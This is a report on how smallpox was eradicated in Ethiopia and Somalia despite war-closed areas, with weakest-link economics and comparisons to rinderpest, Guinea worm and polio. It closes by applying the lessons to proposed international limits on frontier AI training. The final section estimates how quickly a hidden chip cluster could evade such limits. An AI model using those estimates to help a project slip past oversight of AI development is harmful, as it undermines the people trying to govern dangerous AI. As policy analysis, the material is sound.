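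These surveys make 70% a reasonable guess for the chance that one search would find an existing outbreak. Each search would then miss it with a probability of 0.3. If the searches were independent, the probability that six in a row would miss it is

0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007, or about 0.07%.

The calculation fails if the searches keep missing the same places. An average of 70% can conceal very different situations:

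| Where the outbreak might be | Chance that one search finds it | Chance that six searches miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Every area is equally easy to search | 70% | 0.07% |
| 10% of outbreaks are where no team goes; elsewhere each search finds 78% | 70% | 10% |
| 30% of outbreaks are where no team goes; elsewhere each search finds all | 70% | 30% |

Searches beyond the sixth would hardly change the last two results unless searchers could enter the closed areas or get information from them some other way.

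The Somali surveys may show this problem. The share of nomads who had seen a searcher was 73%, 76%, 67% and 74% in four successive quarters. If the question covered all the searches so far, and each search reached a new random 70% of nomads, the share should have risen towards 100%. It may have stayed steady because the searchers missed the same families each time, or equally because the interviewers asked only about the latest search. In Somalia the nomads' movements reduced the danger of repeatedly missing the same families, because a family that one team missed in the bush might be camped near a road or a well a few months later. People in a district closed by war had less chance of meeting a search team.

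### One search of Ethiopia

Ethiopia's programme had about 1,000 staff and tried at first to search as often as Somalia's did. Most rural Ethiopians now belonged to farmers' associations, cooperatives of 500 to 1,000 people. In 1977 local teams were supposed to visit each of the roughly 20,000 associations four times. They reached 86% of the associations, but visited some only once and many others several times.

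Keith Dumbell of Britain and P. N. Shrestha, who ran Nepal's smallpox programme, visited Ethiopia as outside experts in June 1978. Their visit led WHO and the Ethiopian government to replace the repeated, incomplete searches with a single thorough one. Between November 1978 and April 1979, workers visited 20,322 of the 20,828 associations and about half of all rural houses. By WHO's count they covered 20 million people, two-thirds of the population, but neighbours had answered for many of them. Supervisors investigated 7,260 cases of fever with a rash, and other searches, which covered 760 of the 929 towns, found another 2,500, but none of these cases was smallpox.

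A single search gives only one chance to find an outbreak, but a late search can also reveal earlier outbreaks. Searchers asked villagers when they had last seen smallpox, and people usually remembered, so a reliable answer in early 1979 covered the previous two years as well as the day of the visit.

Some places needed expeditions of their own. Gambella, a remote awraja on the Sudanese border with 140,000 people, had reported no smallpox since the campaign began, but it had been searched only once before, by two people on foot in 1972. In March and April 1978 about 60 staff searched it using helicopters and boats. Where they found houses empty, they walked along the river until they found the people who had moved there. They investigated 36 suspected cases and found no smallpox.

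In late 1977, Ethiopian staff searched the belt around the occupied Ogaden. They visited 55% of the farmers' associations there in an average month and nearly all of them by the end of the four-month campaign, and sent 272 specimens to the laboratories. The campaign was meant to detect smallpox coming out of the desert and to vaccinate the people the disease would reach first, so it was better at protecting the highlands than at showing what was happening inside the Ogaden.

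Smallpox had occurred in 99 of Ethiopia's 102 awrajas since 1971. In the winter of 1978–1979, teams returned to the site of the last known outbreak in 64 of those awrajas. They found two outbreaks that the programme had never recorded, both from before August 1976, and no sign of any later ones. The absence of later outbreaks was encouraging, but the two unrecorded ones show that the original teams had missed some outbreaks even in districts that were open to them.

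Fighting and the resettlement of villagers kept the teams from returning to the other 35 awrajas, most of them in Eritrea and the Ogaden. Eritrea was less of a concern because smallpox had disappeared there before the war made the countryside inaccessible. The Ogaden had been next to an epidemic until October 1977, and it had 1.4 million people, mostly nomads, in about 200,000 square kilometres. Searchers from Somalia had worked in parts of it during the occupation. After the Ethiopian army retook the main towns in March 1978, guerrillas prevented normal surveillance in the rest of the region. By 1979 Ethiopian teams could search along the desert's western edge. Nobody searched the interior regularly for much of the two years that were supposed to prove smallpox was gone.

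### Refugees and pilgrims

However, people were leaving the Ogaden in large numbers, and their health was evidence about the places they had left. If smallpox had been spreading widely there in 1978, some refugees should have brought it out, as earlier travellers had.

Between 10,000 and 20,000 refugees entered Djibouti in the second half of 1977. Nicole Grasset, a WHO epidemiologist, helped the health service search for smallpox among them that November and December, and staff vaccinated anyone without a scar. The president appealed in four languages for reports, and the government offered a reward of $28. Two searches of the whole country by April 1978 found no smallpox. The second found 20 cases of chickenpox, which suggests that the searchers were detecting rashes. Somalia's programme also monitored the country's refugee camps for smallpox.

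Many others had crossed into northern Kenya for safety, water and grazing. From September 1977 to March 1978, 189 searchers worked in four districts there. They recorded 440,671 contacts with people, including repeat visits, and checked 239 of 242 rumours. Assessors later questioned 905 people, 72% of whom had seen the searchers.

The pilgrimage to Mecca, which had worried delegates to WHO's assembly in May 1977, came only weeks after the last case. More than a million pilgrims were expected. Saudi officials vaccinated every Somali on arrival, regardless of their vaccination certificate. They also asked Somali and Ethiopian pilgrims where they came from and whether there had been smallpox in their villages in the previous three months. Saudi doctors visited the two countries' camps at least twice a week, and Somali surveillance teams travelled with their own pilgrims. Ehsan Shafa of WHO supervised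 the work. All 22 specimens from pilgrims with a rash were negative.

Neither group was a fair sample of the Ogaden's people. Few poor herders could afford a pilgrimage, and a family deep in the desert might not have fled at all. But the refugees came from the area that the teams could not search, so they provided some evidence that another round of searches in the highlands could not.

In May 1978 WHO's assembly added a reward of $1,000 for the first person anywhere to report a confirmed case of smallpox caught from another person. The offer brought in reports from many countries, including France and the United States, but nobody ever collected the reward.

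### The commissions

WHO had a stake in announcing success, so it asked outside experts to judge the evidence. Its first commission, for South America in 1973, did this poorly. Brazil was the main country under review, yet it insisted that a Brazilian health official be chairman, and the commission examined the records superficially. For Indonesia the next year, WHO chose members from Australia and Malaysia, neighbouring countries that would suffer if smallpox came back. Both members arrived very doubtful. WHO's staff welcomed this because sceptics who changed their minds would convince other people.

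A commission could examine only a tiny part of a population. Its members studied the country's own report, chose places to visit and judged whether the surveillance there would have found a case. They could then declare themselves satisfied or list the further work needed.

Ethiopia was the hardest case and received extra visits. Dumbell and Shrestha went in 1978, and seven commission members followed in April 1979, seeing parts of 70 of the 102 awrajas, mainly in the highlands. The final commission could therefore concentrate on the Ogaden in October, using an aeroplane and helicopters. Separate commissions worked in Somalia, Kenya and Djibouti in the same weeks. The four commissions, with 20 members in total, were all satisfied that smallpox was gone.

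The commissions' independence had limits. Well before they finished, WHO was aiming to make the announcement exactly two years after Ali Maow Maalin's rash appeared, and it had already made arrangements with the world's media. On 11 October, while the members were still in the field, *Findings on smallpox* (1979), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported the planned meeting. A commission that asked for another six months would have disrupted a large public event. Two people who had run the campaign, Donald Henderson and Abdullahi Deria, also took part in the final review as members of the Global Commission, which certified worldwide eradication in December 1979. Still, the sceptics on the Indonesian commission and the change of method in Ethiopia show that outside members could affect the work as well as approve it.

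On 26 October 1979, in Nairobi, Jan Kostrzewski, the Polish chairman of the Ethiopian commission, reported to Halfdan Mahler that smallpox had gone from the Horn of Africa. Mahler cabled the news to every member state. The commissions recommended that the four countries stop vaccinating against smallpox and stop asking travellers for certificates. The Global Commission still had to decide whether China was free of smallpox. It did so on 9 December, and the World Health Assembly accepted its findings the following May.

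### The evidence in 1979 and since

The proof was very strong for Somalia, where the whole country was accessible and the evidence included repeated searches, checks by separate teams and 2,720 negative specimens. It was good for most of highland Ethiopia, but for the interior of the Ogaden it rested mainly on inference. A few patients in a closed district could have gone unnoticed in any given month. Smallpox could have persisted there for two years only if it had kept spreading without causing an epidemic or reaching any of the refugee groups that were examined. This was very unlikely, but the commissions could not rule it out by searching.

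The end of routine vaccination tested the conclusion that smallpox was gone more severely than any search could. Fifty-two countries were still vaccinating routinely at the end of 1980, seven a year later, and none by the end of 1985. Each year more children grew up without protection, so any surviving chain of transmission would have spread faster and been harder to overlook.

WHO kept an international register of suspected cases. According to *Post-Eradication Operations*, another chapter of the WHO history, WHO received 131 reports between 1980 and 1986, all of them false. Chickenpox accounted for 54, measles for 19 and other skin diseases for 16, and the remaining 42 were mistakes by the news media. In one of these mistakes, in November 1984, *Newsweek* listed smallpox among the diseases spreading in the Ethiopian famine. WHO checked with health staff in the country, who had seen measles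 but no smallpox.

In 1997 William Foege and Walter Dowdle, both former leaders of CDC, noted that smallpox had not returned in twenty years from an animal, a corpse or a variolator's store of scabs. It has still not returned from any of these after 49 years. An undetected chain of transmission could not plausibly have lasted that long among people with so little immunity, in the Ogaden or anywhere else.

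## How one uncontrolled area can defeat a global campaign

Between 1967 and 1973 the number of countries with endemic smallpox fell from 31 to five, as Henderson recalls in the interview *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*. Clearing those five, and then Somalia, took another four years. During that time, countries that had eliminated the disease could be reinfected. Sudan was free of smallpox in 1967, but travellers from Ethiopia brought it back within a year and it became endemic again. In 1971 an Ethiopian cattle herder started an outbreak of 46 cases in Kenya. Until the last infected district was clear, every other country had to keep vaccinating or risk an epidemic.

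Economists call a joint effort whose result depends on the least successful participant a weakest-link problem.

### The arithmetic

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, wrote the rule as

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ),

where each x is one participant's contribution and X is how much of the common good everybody gets. In most joint efforts the contributions add up, so a generous participant can make up for a lazy one. Under the weakest-link rule, extra effort in nineteen places does nothing for the twentieth.

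Scott Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, applied the rule to infectious disease. If each patient infects R₀ others when nobody is immune, the disease dies out in a country once the immune share of its population reaches

p_c = 1 − 1/R₀.

Eradication requires every country to reach that level, so the lowest p anywhere must be at least p_c. The same formula, with an R₀ of about 1.76, gave the estimate that new outbreaks among southern Somali nomads would stop increasing once 43% of people were protected. For polio, Barrett gives an R₀ of about 6, which puts the threshold at 83%. For measles, R₀ can be more than twice as high, which puts the threshold above 90%. The formula does not account for isolating patients, which lowers the share of people who must be immune.

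Suppose a campaign has 20 areas to clear and a 95% chance of success in each, independently of the others. The chance of clearing all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If a campaign must succeed in all of 20 independent areas, each area needs a 99.5% chance of success to give the campaign a 90% chance. If 19 areas have a 95% chance and one has only a 50% chance, the campaign's chance is 19%. Raising the weak area to 95% nearly doubles that, whereas making success certain in one of the other areas raises it only to 20%. This is a reason to send the best staff to the worst area, which the Ethiopian programme did in the highlands but failed to do in the Ogaden.

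Real areas are not independent. An infected district can reinfect its neighbours, which lowers the chance of complete success below 36%. But a shortage of money or vaccine affects every area at once, so areas also tend to succeed or fail together, which raises that chance.

A campaign can also make a second attempt in each area. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that both fail in a given area is 0.25%, and the chance of clearing all 20 areas rises to 95%. But the second attempt helps only if the cause of the first failure is gone. A war that closed a district last year may still keep it closed this year, and repeated searches can keep missing the same families.

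An area where nobody carries out a global campaign's measures defeats the campaign mainly by outlasting the support for it. *Lessons and Benefits*, the closing chapter of the WHO history, says it was hard to keep most governments and agencies interested in smallpox for more than five or six years. The intensified programme needed nearly eleven. Campaigns in the 1950s and 1960s dramatically reduced yaws, a bacterial disease that penicillin cures, but money and attention declined along with the cases, and the disease came back in many African countries. Failure can also damage later campaigns. After malaria eradication failed, several aid agencies adopted a policy of not funding another eradication effort, which hurt the smallpox programme.

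### When a country clears itself

People have less reason to shirk in weakest-link problems than in other joint efforts. Someone who shirks in an ordinary joint effort still enjoys what the others provide, but under the weakest-link rule a shirker lowers the result for everyone, including themselves. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and found that participants free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under a rule where only the largest contribution counted.

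Many countries cleared themselves of smallpox with little help. WHO's assembly first resolved to eradicate the disease in 1959 but provided hardly any money. Some 30 countries still stopped transmission in the next seven years, according to Miller, Barrett and Henderson in *Control and Eradication*.

Whether the last countries will do the same depends on what they gain. Barrett, in *Eradication versus control*, distinguishes four situations.

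| Value of getting rid of the disease | What countries do if left alone |
|---|---|
| Less than the cost, even for the world as a whole | They control the disease but do not eradicate it |
| More than the cost for every country, whatever the others do | Each country clears itself |
| More than the cost for every country, but only once all the others are clear | They finish if each trusts the others to finish; otherwise they all settle for control |
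| More than the cost for the world, but less for the last country | The last country holds out unless others pay or force it |

When the last infected country eliminates smallpox, the whole world can stop vaccinating, but that country's government counts only the benefit to itself. That benefit has also shrunk, because no new cases arrive from abroad. WHO could not force a government to act because, as Barrett points out, WHO's constitution lets it adopt regulations but not punish a state that ignores them.

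Eradication differs from control in who has a reason to pay. When one country merely controls a disease, its neighbours import fewer cases and have less reason to vaccinate their own people. A rich country that has already eliminated the disease at home must keep vaccinating as long as there are cases anywhere, so paying for better control abroad is aid. Paying to remove the last cases is an investment, because the country can then stop vaccinating. At a discount rate of 3%, a saving of $1 million a year for ever is worth about $33 million today. For the same reason, Barrett argues, it never makes sense to hold a disease permanently at a very low level if eradication is possible. That would mean paying nearly the full cost of eradication every year, for ever.

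The theory assumes that governments can carry out what they choose to do, but many could not do so for smallpox. India stood to gain about as much as the United States, at an extra cost of only some $17 million, but its attempt to eliminate the disease had failed because it lacked technical and managerial skill. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) attributes the need for foreign help to this lack of capacity.

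Ethiopia lacked capacity, and its economic interest in finishing also declined as the campaign went on. The WHO history values each smallpox death in India at about $825 in lost production. Ethiopia recorded 26,329 cases in 1971. If only one case in ten was recorded and 2% of patients died, deaths at the Indian value cost the country about $4.3 million that year, far more than the $334,000 that WHO and the government spent on smallpox. In 1975 Ethiopia recorded 3,935 cases. At the same fatality rate, that means about 80 deaths and a loss of $65,000, while WHO and the government spent $1.86 million. Even if there were ten times as many cases as recorded, the spending was nearly three times the loss.

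These values are crude, since they count only lost earnings and ignore the likelihood that smallpox would have increased again if the work had stopped. But they suggest that Ethiopia had good reason to fight smallpox in 1971 and much less reason of its own to pay for removing the last few thousand cases. *Towards the endgame and beyond*, a paper on the last stages of disease elimination, uses Ethiopia as an example of a country whose own health priorities did not include eradication, because famine was a much bigger problem than mild smallpox. The paper describes a similar change among individuals, who see less reason to be vaccinated as a disease becomes rare. Those who refuse then make up a growing share of the people still at risk.

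### Who paid for the Horn

| Spending on smallpox | US$ million |
|---|---|
| WHO in Ethiopia, 1969–1979 | 13.5 |
| Ethiopian government, 1969–1979 | 1.4 |
| Direct aid from other governments to Ethiopia | 1.4 |
| WHO in Somalia, 1967–1979 | 6.5 |
| All international spending worldwide, 1967–1979 | 98 |
| All endemic countries' own spending, 1967–1979 | about 200 |
| United States, cost of protecting itself in 1968 alone | 150 |

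The figures for the two countries come from *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen* and *Somalia and Djibouti*, and the rest from *Lessons and Benefits*. WHO's spending includes money that governments gave to its voluntary fund.

In most of the world, the endemic countries paid about two-thirds of the cost of eradication. Henderson, quoted in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, argued that they spent little more on eradication than they had already been spending on control. Ethiopia had no control budget to redirect, and its government paid about 8% of the recorded cost of its programme, mostly as salaries. *Challenges to global measles eradication* says that international agencies provided almost all the money in Somalia, for smallpox and later for polio.

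In those years, 28% of WHO's smallpox spending went to the two countries, although they had a tiny share of the world's cases. Nearly half of that money, $9.4 million of $20 million, went on proving that smallpox had gone from a region at war, in the years after the last cases (1977 to 1979 in Ethiopia, and 1978 and 1979 in Somalia).

WHO's work in Ethiopia and Somalia was very cheap for the countries that had already eliminated smallpox. Protecting itself against the disease cost the United States $150 million in 1968, including 14.2 million vaccinations, treatment for people harmed by them, lost working time and checks on travellers. WHO's total spending in Ethiopia and Somalia equalled about seven weeks of those costs. The comparison overstates what the United States still had to gain in 1976, because it had stopped vaccinating children routinely in 1972 and was already saving part of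 this money. But stopping was safe only if smallpox kept declining.

Barrett estimates that the benefit of eradication was about 450 times its cost, comparing a saving of $1.35 billion a year with roughly $100 million of international funding. The ratio falls to about 150 to 1 if the endemic countries' $200 million is included. By the same method, the United States could have paid the entire international bill and got back 50 times its money.

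The campaign was short of money almost to the end. Barrett cites Henderson's figure that donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the programme's first seven years. He suggests that each rich country hoped the others would pay, and that the savings from eradication were spread so thinly within each country that nobody lobbied for them. Even when paying for the last country is plainly worthwhile, someone still has to raise the money.

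The savings also gave the last infected country a strong bargaining position. Somalia's health minister asked for $2 million to allow a national search, which was less than smallpox had cost the United States every five days in 1968. But the savings went to national treasuries, while WHO had to find the $2 million in its own small budget.

### No authority, a rival authority, an unwilling government

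The economic theory fits some holdouts in the Horn badly. It treats each country as a single decision-maker that weighs costs and benefits, but in those places nobody was in a position to decide.

Parts of the Blue Nile gorge had no effective authority. Nobody could sign an agreement, accept a payment or guarantee a team's safety, so each village had to be persuaded separately. Money helped only indirectly, by paying for guards, local recruits and more time. An area without authority also has nobody who can threaten or bargain on its behalf, and nobody organised enough to hide an epidemic. Outsiders do not know what is happening there because they cannot go and look.

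Where a rival authority was in control, as in rural Eritrea or the Ogaden under the WSLF, someone could give the programme permission to work. Asking for it was difficult because a UN agency works through the recognised government, which may regard any arrangement with rebels as support for them. Economists propose paying for access when a country is reluctant, but paying rebels could mean financing a war. The programme mostly relied on staff whom the rebels knew, and it paid those staff rather than the movement.

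A government that refuses or conceals presents the opposite problem, because the country has roads, hospitals and police, but the authority that runs them won't cooperate. Ethiopia's health ministry before 1970 and Somalia's in 1976 both changed their positions under pressure, without force. Economists' remedies work best here, because one office can change the policy for a whole country. But a government that conceals cases can mislead a campaign more thoroughly than any guerrilla movement. WHO staff knew they had not searched the closed districts of Ethiopia, whereas they wrongly believed they knew how many patients were in the Mogadishu hospital.

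Control of most of the Ogaden changed three times between early 1976 and early 1978. Each change made the existing arrangements for access useless, except for the use of searchers who lived there.

### Rinderpest and the herders' own vaccinators

Rinderpest, a viral disease that killed whole herds of cattle, is the only other disease that people have eradicated worldwide. Like smallpox, it disappeared last from the Horn. *Rinderpest Eradication* (Mariner, House and colleagues, 2012) describes the virus as entrenched at the end in the herding areas of the Greater Horn of Africa, where government was weak, security poor and infrastructure scarce.

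Vaccine quality was not the main obstacle to eradicating rinderpest. Walter Plowright, a British veterinarian in Kenya, had produced a safe and effective vaccine decades earlier, and mass vaccination had eliminated the disease from Europe and most of Asia. In Africa, a first international campaign controlled rinderpest but did not eradicate it, and a major epidemic followed. *Strategies for the Global Eradication of Peste des Petits Ruminants* attributes this partly to a failure to win over cattle keepers. It also records a warning that patchy vaccination could be worse than none, because it made the remaining infection harder to detect. In the next campaign, remoteness, political crises and insecurity kept vaccinators away from many herds and delayed success, according to *Human and Animal Vaccination Delivery to Remote Nomadic Families, Chad*.

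Two changes made the closed areas reachable. First, the veterinarian Jeffrey Mariner developed a form of the vaccine that needed no refrigeration in the field for 30 days. *New analysis in 'Science' tells how world eradicated deadliest cattle plague*, from the International Livestock Research Institute, where Mariner later worked, reports this figure and says the vaccine kept for eight months at 37 °C. A vaccinator could now carry it on foot for weeks. Mariner and his colleagues then trained herders as animal health workers, who could work where government vets could not because they already belonged to the communities whose cattle needed vaccinating.

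The strategy also changed. Attempts to vaccinate every national herd every year had failed in Ethiopia, Uganda and Sudan. Programmes succeeded within a few years after they began concentrating on communities known to be infected, according to a review of animal vaccination in *A Novel Integrated and Labile eHealth System for Monitoring Dog Rabies Vaccination*. The smallpox programme had made a similar change when it added surveillance and containment to mass vaccination.

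ILRI's *Rinderpest* reports that Tom Olaka, one of the local animal health workers, identified the last outbreak in cattle in 2000, in the borderlands of Uganda, Sudan and Kenya. The virus appeared once more in 2001, in wild buffalo in Kenya, at the edge of the Somali herders' range. It was formally declared extinct in 2011, so proving this took about ten years, compared with two for smallpox.

Several of the campaign's leaders argued in *Science* that the key innovation was social and cultural rather than technological, according to WRVO (2012). They were describing their own work, and the social and technological innovations are hard to separate, because a herder trained as a vaccinator would have been little use with a vaccine that spoiled in the heat. Mariner himself credited the combination, in an interview that Tufts Now's *15 Years After the Eradication of Rinderpest, Lessons Still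 Ring True* (2026) quotes.

Heat makes it harder to eradicate peste des petits ruminants, a disease of sheep and goats related to rinderpest, by the target date of 2030. One dose of vaccine usually protects an animal for life, but most of the vaccine has to stay between 2 and 8 °C until it is used. *Epidemiological and Operational Constraints on the Feasibility of Peste des Petits Ruminants* identifies this as a serious bottleneck in the hot, poor regions where the disease is most common. Researchers have made more stable versions, but teams that cannot count on having them must keep the vaccine cold, as rinderpest teams had to before 1990.

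The rinderpest campaign also had an advantage that the smallpox campaign in the Horn lacked. Rinderpest killed the cattle that herders depended on for their livelihood, so herders had much more to gain from vaccinating their cattle than families had from vaccinating their children against a form of smallpox that killed 2% of patients or fewer. This probably helped the vaccinators in places where no official could have protected them.

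### Guinea worm and a ceasefire

Guinea worm is a parasite that people catch by drinking water containing tiny infected crustaceans. The adult female, up to a metre long, emerges through a painful sore in the skin and releases larvae if the patient steps into a pond. There is no vaccine or medicine for it. WHO's assembly endorsed the campaign against it in 1986. Campaign workers persuade people to filter their water and stay out of ponds while a worm is emerging, and they treat the water to kill the larvae.

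In 1995 Sudan's civil war kept health workers out of many villages in the south that had Guinea worm disease. Jimmy Carter, the former US president whose foundation led the campaign against the disease, persuaded the government and the rebels to stop fighting for nearly six months so that the health work could go ahead. The campaign got the rebels' consent openly, through their leaders, whereas the smallpox campaign in Ethiopia had depended on personal contacts and tolerance.

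The six-month ceasefire was long enough to hand out filters, train village volunteers and find out which villages were infected. It was too short to interrupt transmission, because Guinea worm takes about a year to emerge after someone drinks the larvae. Anyone infected just before the ceasefire would still have been carrying the parasite when the ceasefire ended. Only the work that villagers could continue by themselves lasted, and South Sudan still had cases nearly three decades later.

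The campaign has nevertheless reduced human cases from millions a year to a few dozen at most. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* notes that the disease does not affect the developed world, so ending it saves rich countries nothing. Charity and governments' aid budgets have still paid for the campaign, which does not fit well with the theory that rich countries fund eradication because they benefit. The smallpox campaign's leaders were too pessimistic in 1988, when they expected donors' lack of interest to be one of the main problems.

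*Lessons and Benefits* treats Guinea worm as a disease with no important animal host and describes the prospects for eradicating any disease that has one as "nil given present technology". Since 2012, however, the campaign has found the worm in large numbers of dogs, mainly in Chad, and infected animals now far outnumber human patients. Villagers have to tie up their dogs to keep them out of ponds, and they have to bury fish waste so that the dogs do not eat the parasite.

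### Polio and the limits of payment

Polio is the best test of the idea that rich countries can end a disease by paying for it. In 2004 Barrett estimated that the world would save $1.5 billion a year once polio vaccination stopped, and the United States alone $230 million. Rotary International, a network of service clubs, was giving money and lobbying governments, support that the smallpox campaign never had. The polio programme has had far more money than the smallpox campaign, and it expected to reach zero cases around 2005. More than twenty years later, wild poliovirus is still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

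The main obstacles to eradicating polio have been refusal and lack of access. In 2003 the government of Kano, a state in northern Nigeria, suspended polio vaccination after rumours that the vaccine was harmful, and the virus spread to countries that had been free of it. Barrett thought at the time that Kano might be the weakest link. The programme responded to the spread by naming the places that were falling behind. Kano's government, like the health ministries of Ethiopia and Somalia, changed its position under pressure. It resumed vaccination in 2004, and Nigeria eventually got rid of wild poliovirus.

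Armed groups have been harder to persuade. Militants in Pakistan's tribal areas banned vaccination in 2012 and demanded an end to American drone strikes, which no health agency could deliver. Al-Shabaab, the Islamist movement that controls much of southern Somalia, has kept vaccinators out of its territory. The Taliban restricted house-to-house vaccination in parts of Afghanistan while they were insurgents. After they became the government in 2021, health agencies no longer had to deal with a rival authority, but they still needed the Taliban's consent. The Taliban allowed vaccination to resume but continued to restrict work from house to house.

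The biology of polio makes these restrictions more damaging than similar ones were for smallpox. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, at most one polio infection in 1,000 causes paralysis. If the chance is exactly one in 1,000, the probability that n infections paralyse no one is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% for 1,000 infections and about 5% for 3,000. Nearly every smallpox infection produced a rash, so in 1978 examiners could look for the disease among people leaving the closed Ogaden. A group of refugees could carry poliovirus without showing any sign of it, although laboratories can look for the virus in sewage or stool samples.

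### Features that made the difference

| | Smallpox | Rinderpest | Guinea worm | Polio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people see the infection? | Nearly always | Usually | Yes, when the worm emerges | Once in 1,000 infections or fewer |
| Main tool | One dose of a heat-stable vaccine | A vaccine, heat-stable from 1990 | Filters, water treatment and changed habits | At least three doses of a vaccine that needs refrigeration |
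| Animal hosts | None | Cattle and wildlife | Dogs and other animals | None |
| Who blocked access | Governments, rebels and villagers | Mainly insecurity and distance | War, especially in Sudan | A state government and several armed groups |
| Outcome | Eradicated by 1977 | Eradicated by 2001 | Nearly eradicated | Nearly eradicated |

Four diseases are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature, but some explanations fit them better than others. An animal host does not make eradication impossible, since rinderpest infected wildlife and still disappeared. Polio shows that the lack of an animal host does not guarantee success. Visible cases do not separate the finished campaigns from the unfinished ones either, because Guinea worm is easy to recognise and has not yet been eradicated. They do make it easier to learn about outbreaks in a closed area, because searchers can question travellers,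 and villagers can report cases without a laboratory.

A government's support for a campaign mattered most where it controlled the territory. In Somalia in 1977, a change of policy opened the whole country to the eradication campaign within months. The Pakistani government's support for vaccination was not enough in the areas that militants held.

Both eradicated diseases had a vaccine that one local person could carry into a closed area and use without a refrigerator or a second visit. The campaigns therefore needed less consent, and from fewer people. For smallpox, a few weeks of access to an infected camp could be enough to end an outbreak. Polio teams have to return several times for each child, and keep returning for the children born each year, so they need the consent of each new commander as well as the one who first let them in.

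## Uncontrolled territory and a campaign to stop dangerous AI development

Some researchers and AI company employees want governments to be able to slow or halt the development of the most capable AI systems, because they fear people will lose control of them. Development in a single place could defeat this effort, just as continued smallpox transmission in a single place could have defeated eradication. Whether this could happen somewhere like the Ogaden depends on what AI development requires.

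### Proposals in late 2026

No international agreement limits AI development as of December 2026. There are open letters, company pledges and drafts.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan 2026) describes these as tools for slowing down if it ever becomes necessary, so the signatories were not asking for an immediate slowdown. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed, according to Willison (2026).

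One signatory, Dario Amodei, runs the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, he proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside every leading company, companies in democracies would agree to limit the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a US law, including "speed limits" to stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of building their successors. Amodei still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that even the milder plan was poorly received outside Anthropic.

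US policy so far relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed an accord under which the companies would set up internal controls, hire an external auditor and have a board committee read the results. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also rejected calls to cooperate with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*), although the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A new public movement, Team Human, is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

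Researchers have also drafted treaties. An early one was *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more detailed. They want to stop anyone from building AI that is far more intelligent than people. They propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to this.

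The proposals' precedents come from arms control. The comparisons with smallpox below are this report's inferences from the history of the eradication campaign.

### What smallpox needed and what AI training needs

Smallpox needed to infect only one new susceptible person every two or three weeks to persist. It spread for five months among the Mandeelo group of 44 herders, which required no money or equipment. Bad roads and fighting kept vaccinators out but did not hinder the virus.

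Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, along with electricity, cooling and skilled staff. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. At that rate, even 1,000 would need 1.3 megawatts day and night. Without an electricity grid, supplying that power would take about 8,000 litres of diesel a day, at a typical 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour. In 1975 the loss of one bridge almost left Ethiopia's smallpox teams without petrol, and a hidden computing centre in the same highlands would also be vulnerable to a break in its fuel supply.

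The chips are also hard to obtain unnoticed. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Smallpox did not depend on factories or experts that anyone could watch. Chips also last only a few years, so if governments controlled new production, a hidden stock would slowly wear out, whereas the smallpox virus copied itself in every patient.

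In other ways, chips are harder to control than smallpox was. New smallpox outbreaks would stop increasing once a certain share of people were vaccinated, about 43% in southern Somalia by the earlier estimate. Chips have no such threshold, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their proportion. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million, roughly 5% of the total. Smallpox would not have persisted if an evenly spread 5% of people had been unvaccinated, but a million chips are enough for 1,000 clusters of 1,000.

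A hidden AI project can also stop and start again. WHO could treat two years without a case as proof that smallpox transmission had ended because a chain of infection cannot pause. But operators can switch off a cluster while inspectors are nearby, and a trained model can be stored indefinitely. A stored model resembles the smallpox virus in a laboratory freezer, which caused the Birmingham outbreak after natural transmission had ended. Two years without finding a hidden project would therefore prove much less than two years without finding a smallpox case did.

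### How long a hidden cluster would take

Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would require. Suppose that it is 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in the draft agreement, and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed. A holdout with 1,000 chips would need

10²⁶ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about eight years.

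That is probably longer than the chips would last. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold each year, as researchers have found better methods. After two years at that rate, the same 1,000 chips could do the job in under 11 months.

The holdout would finish soonest by waiting. If it waits t years and then trains with the methods available by then, the total time in years is

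t + 7.9 ÷ 3ᵗ,

which is shortest when t is about two. The project would then be finished after 2.9 years.

Readers can substitute other values for any of these figures. For instance, doubling the number of chips halves the training time, and requiring ten times as many operations multiplies it by ten.

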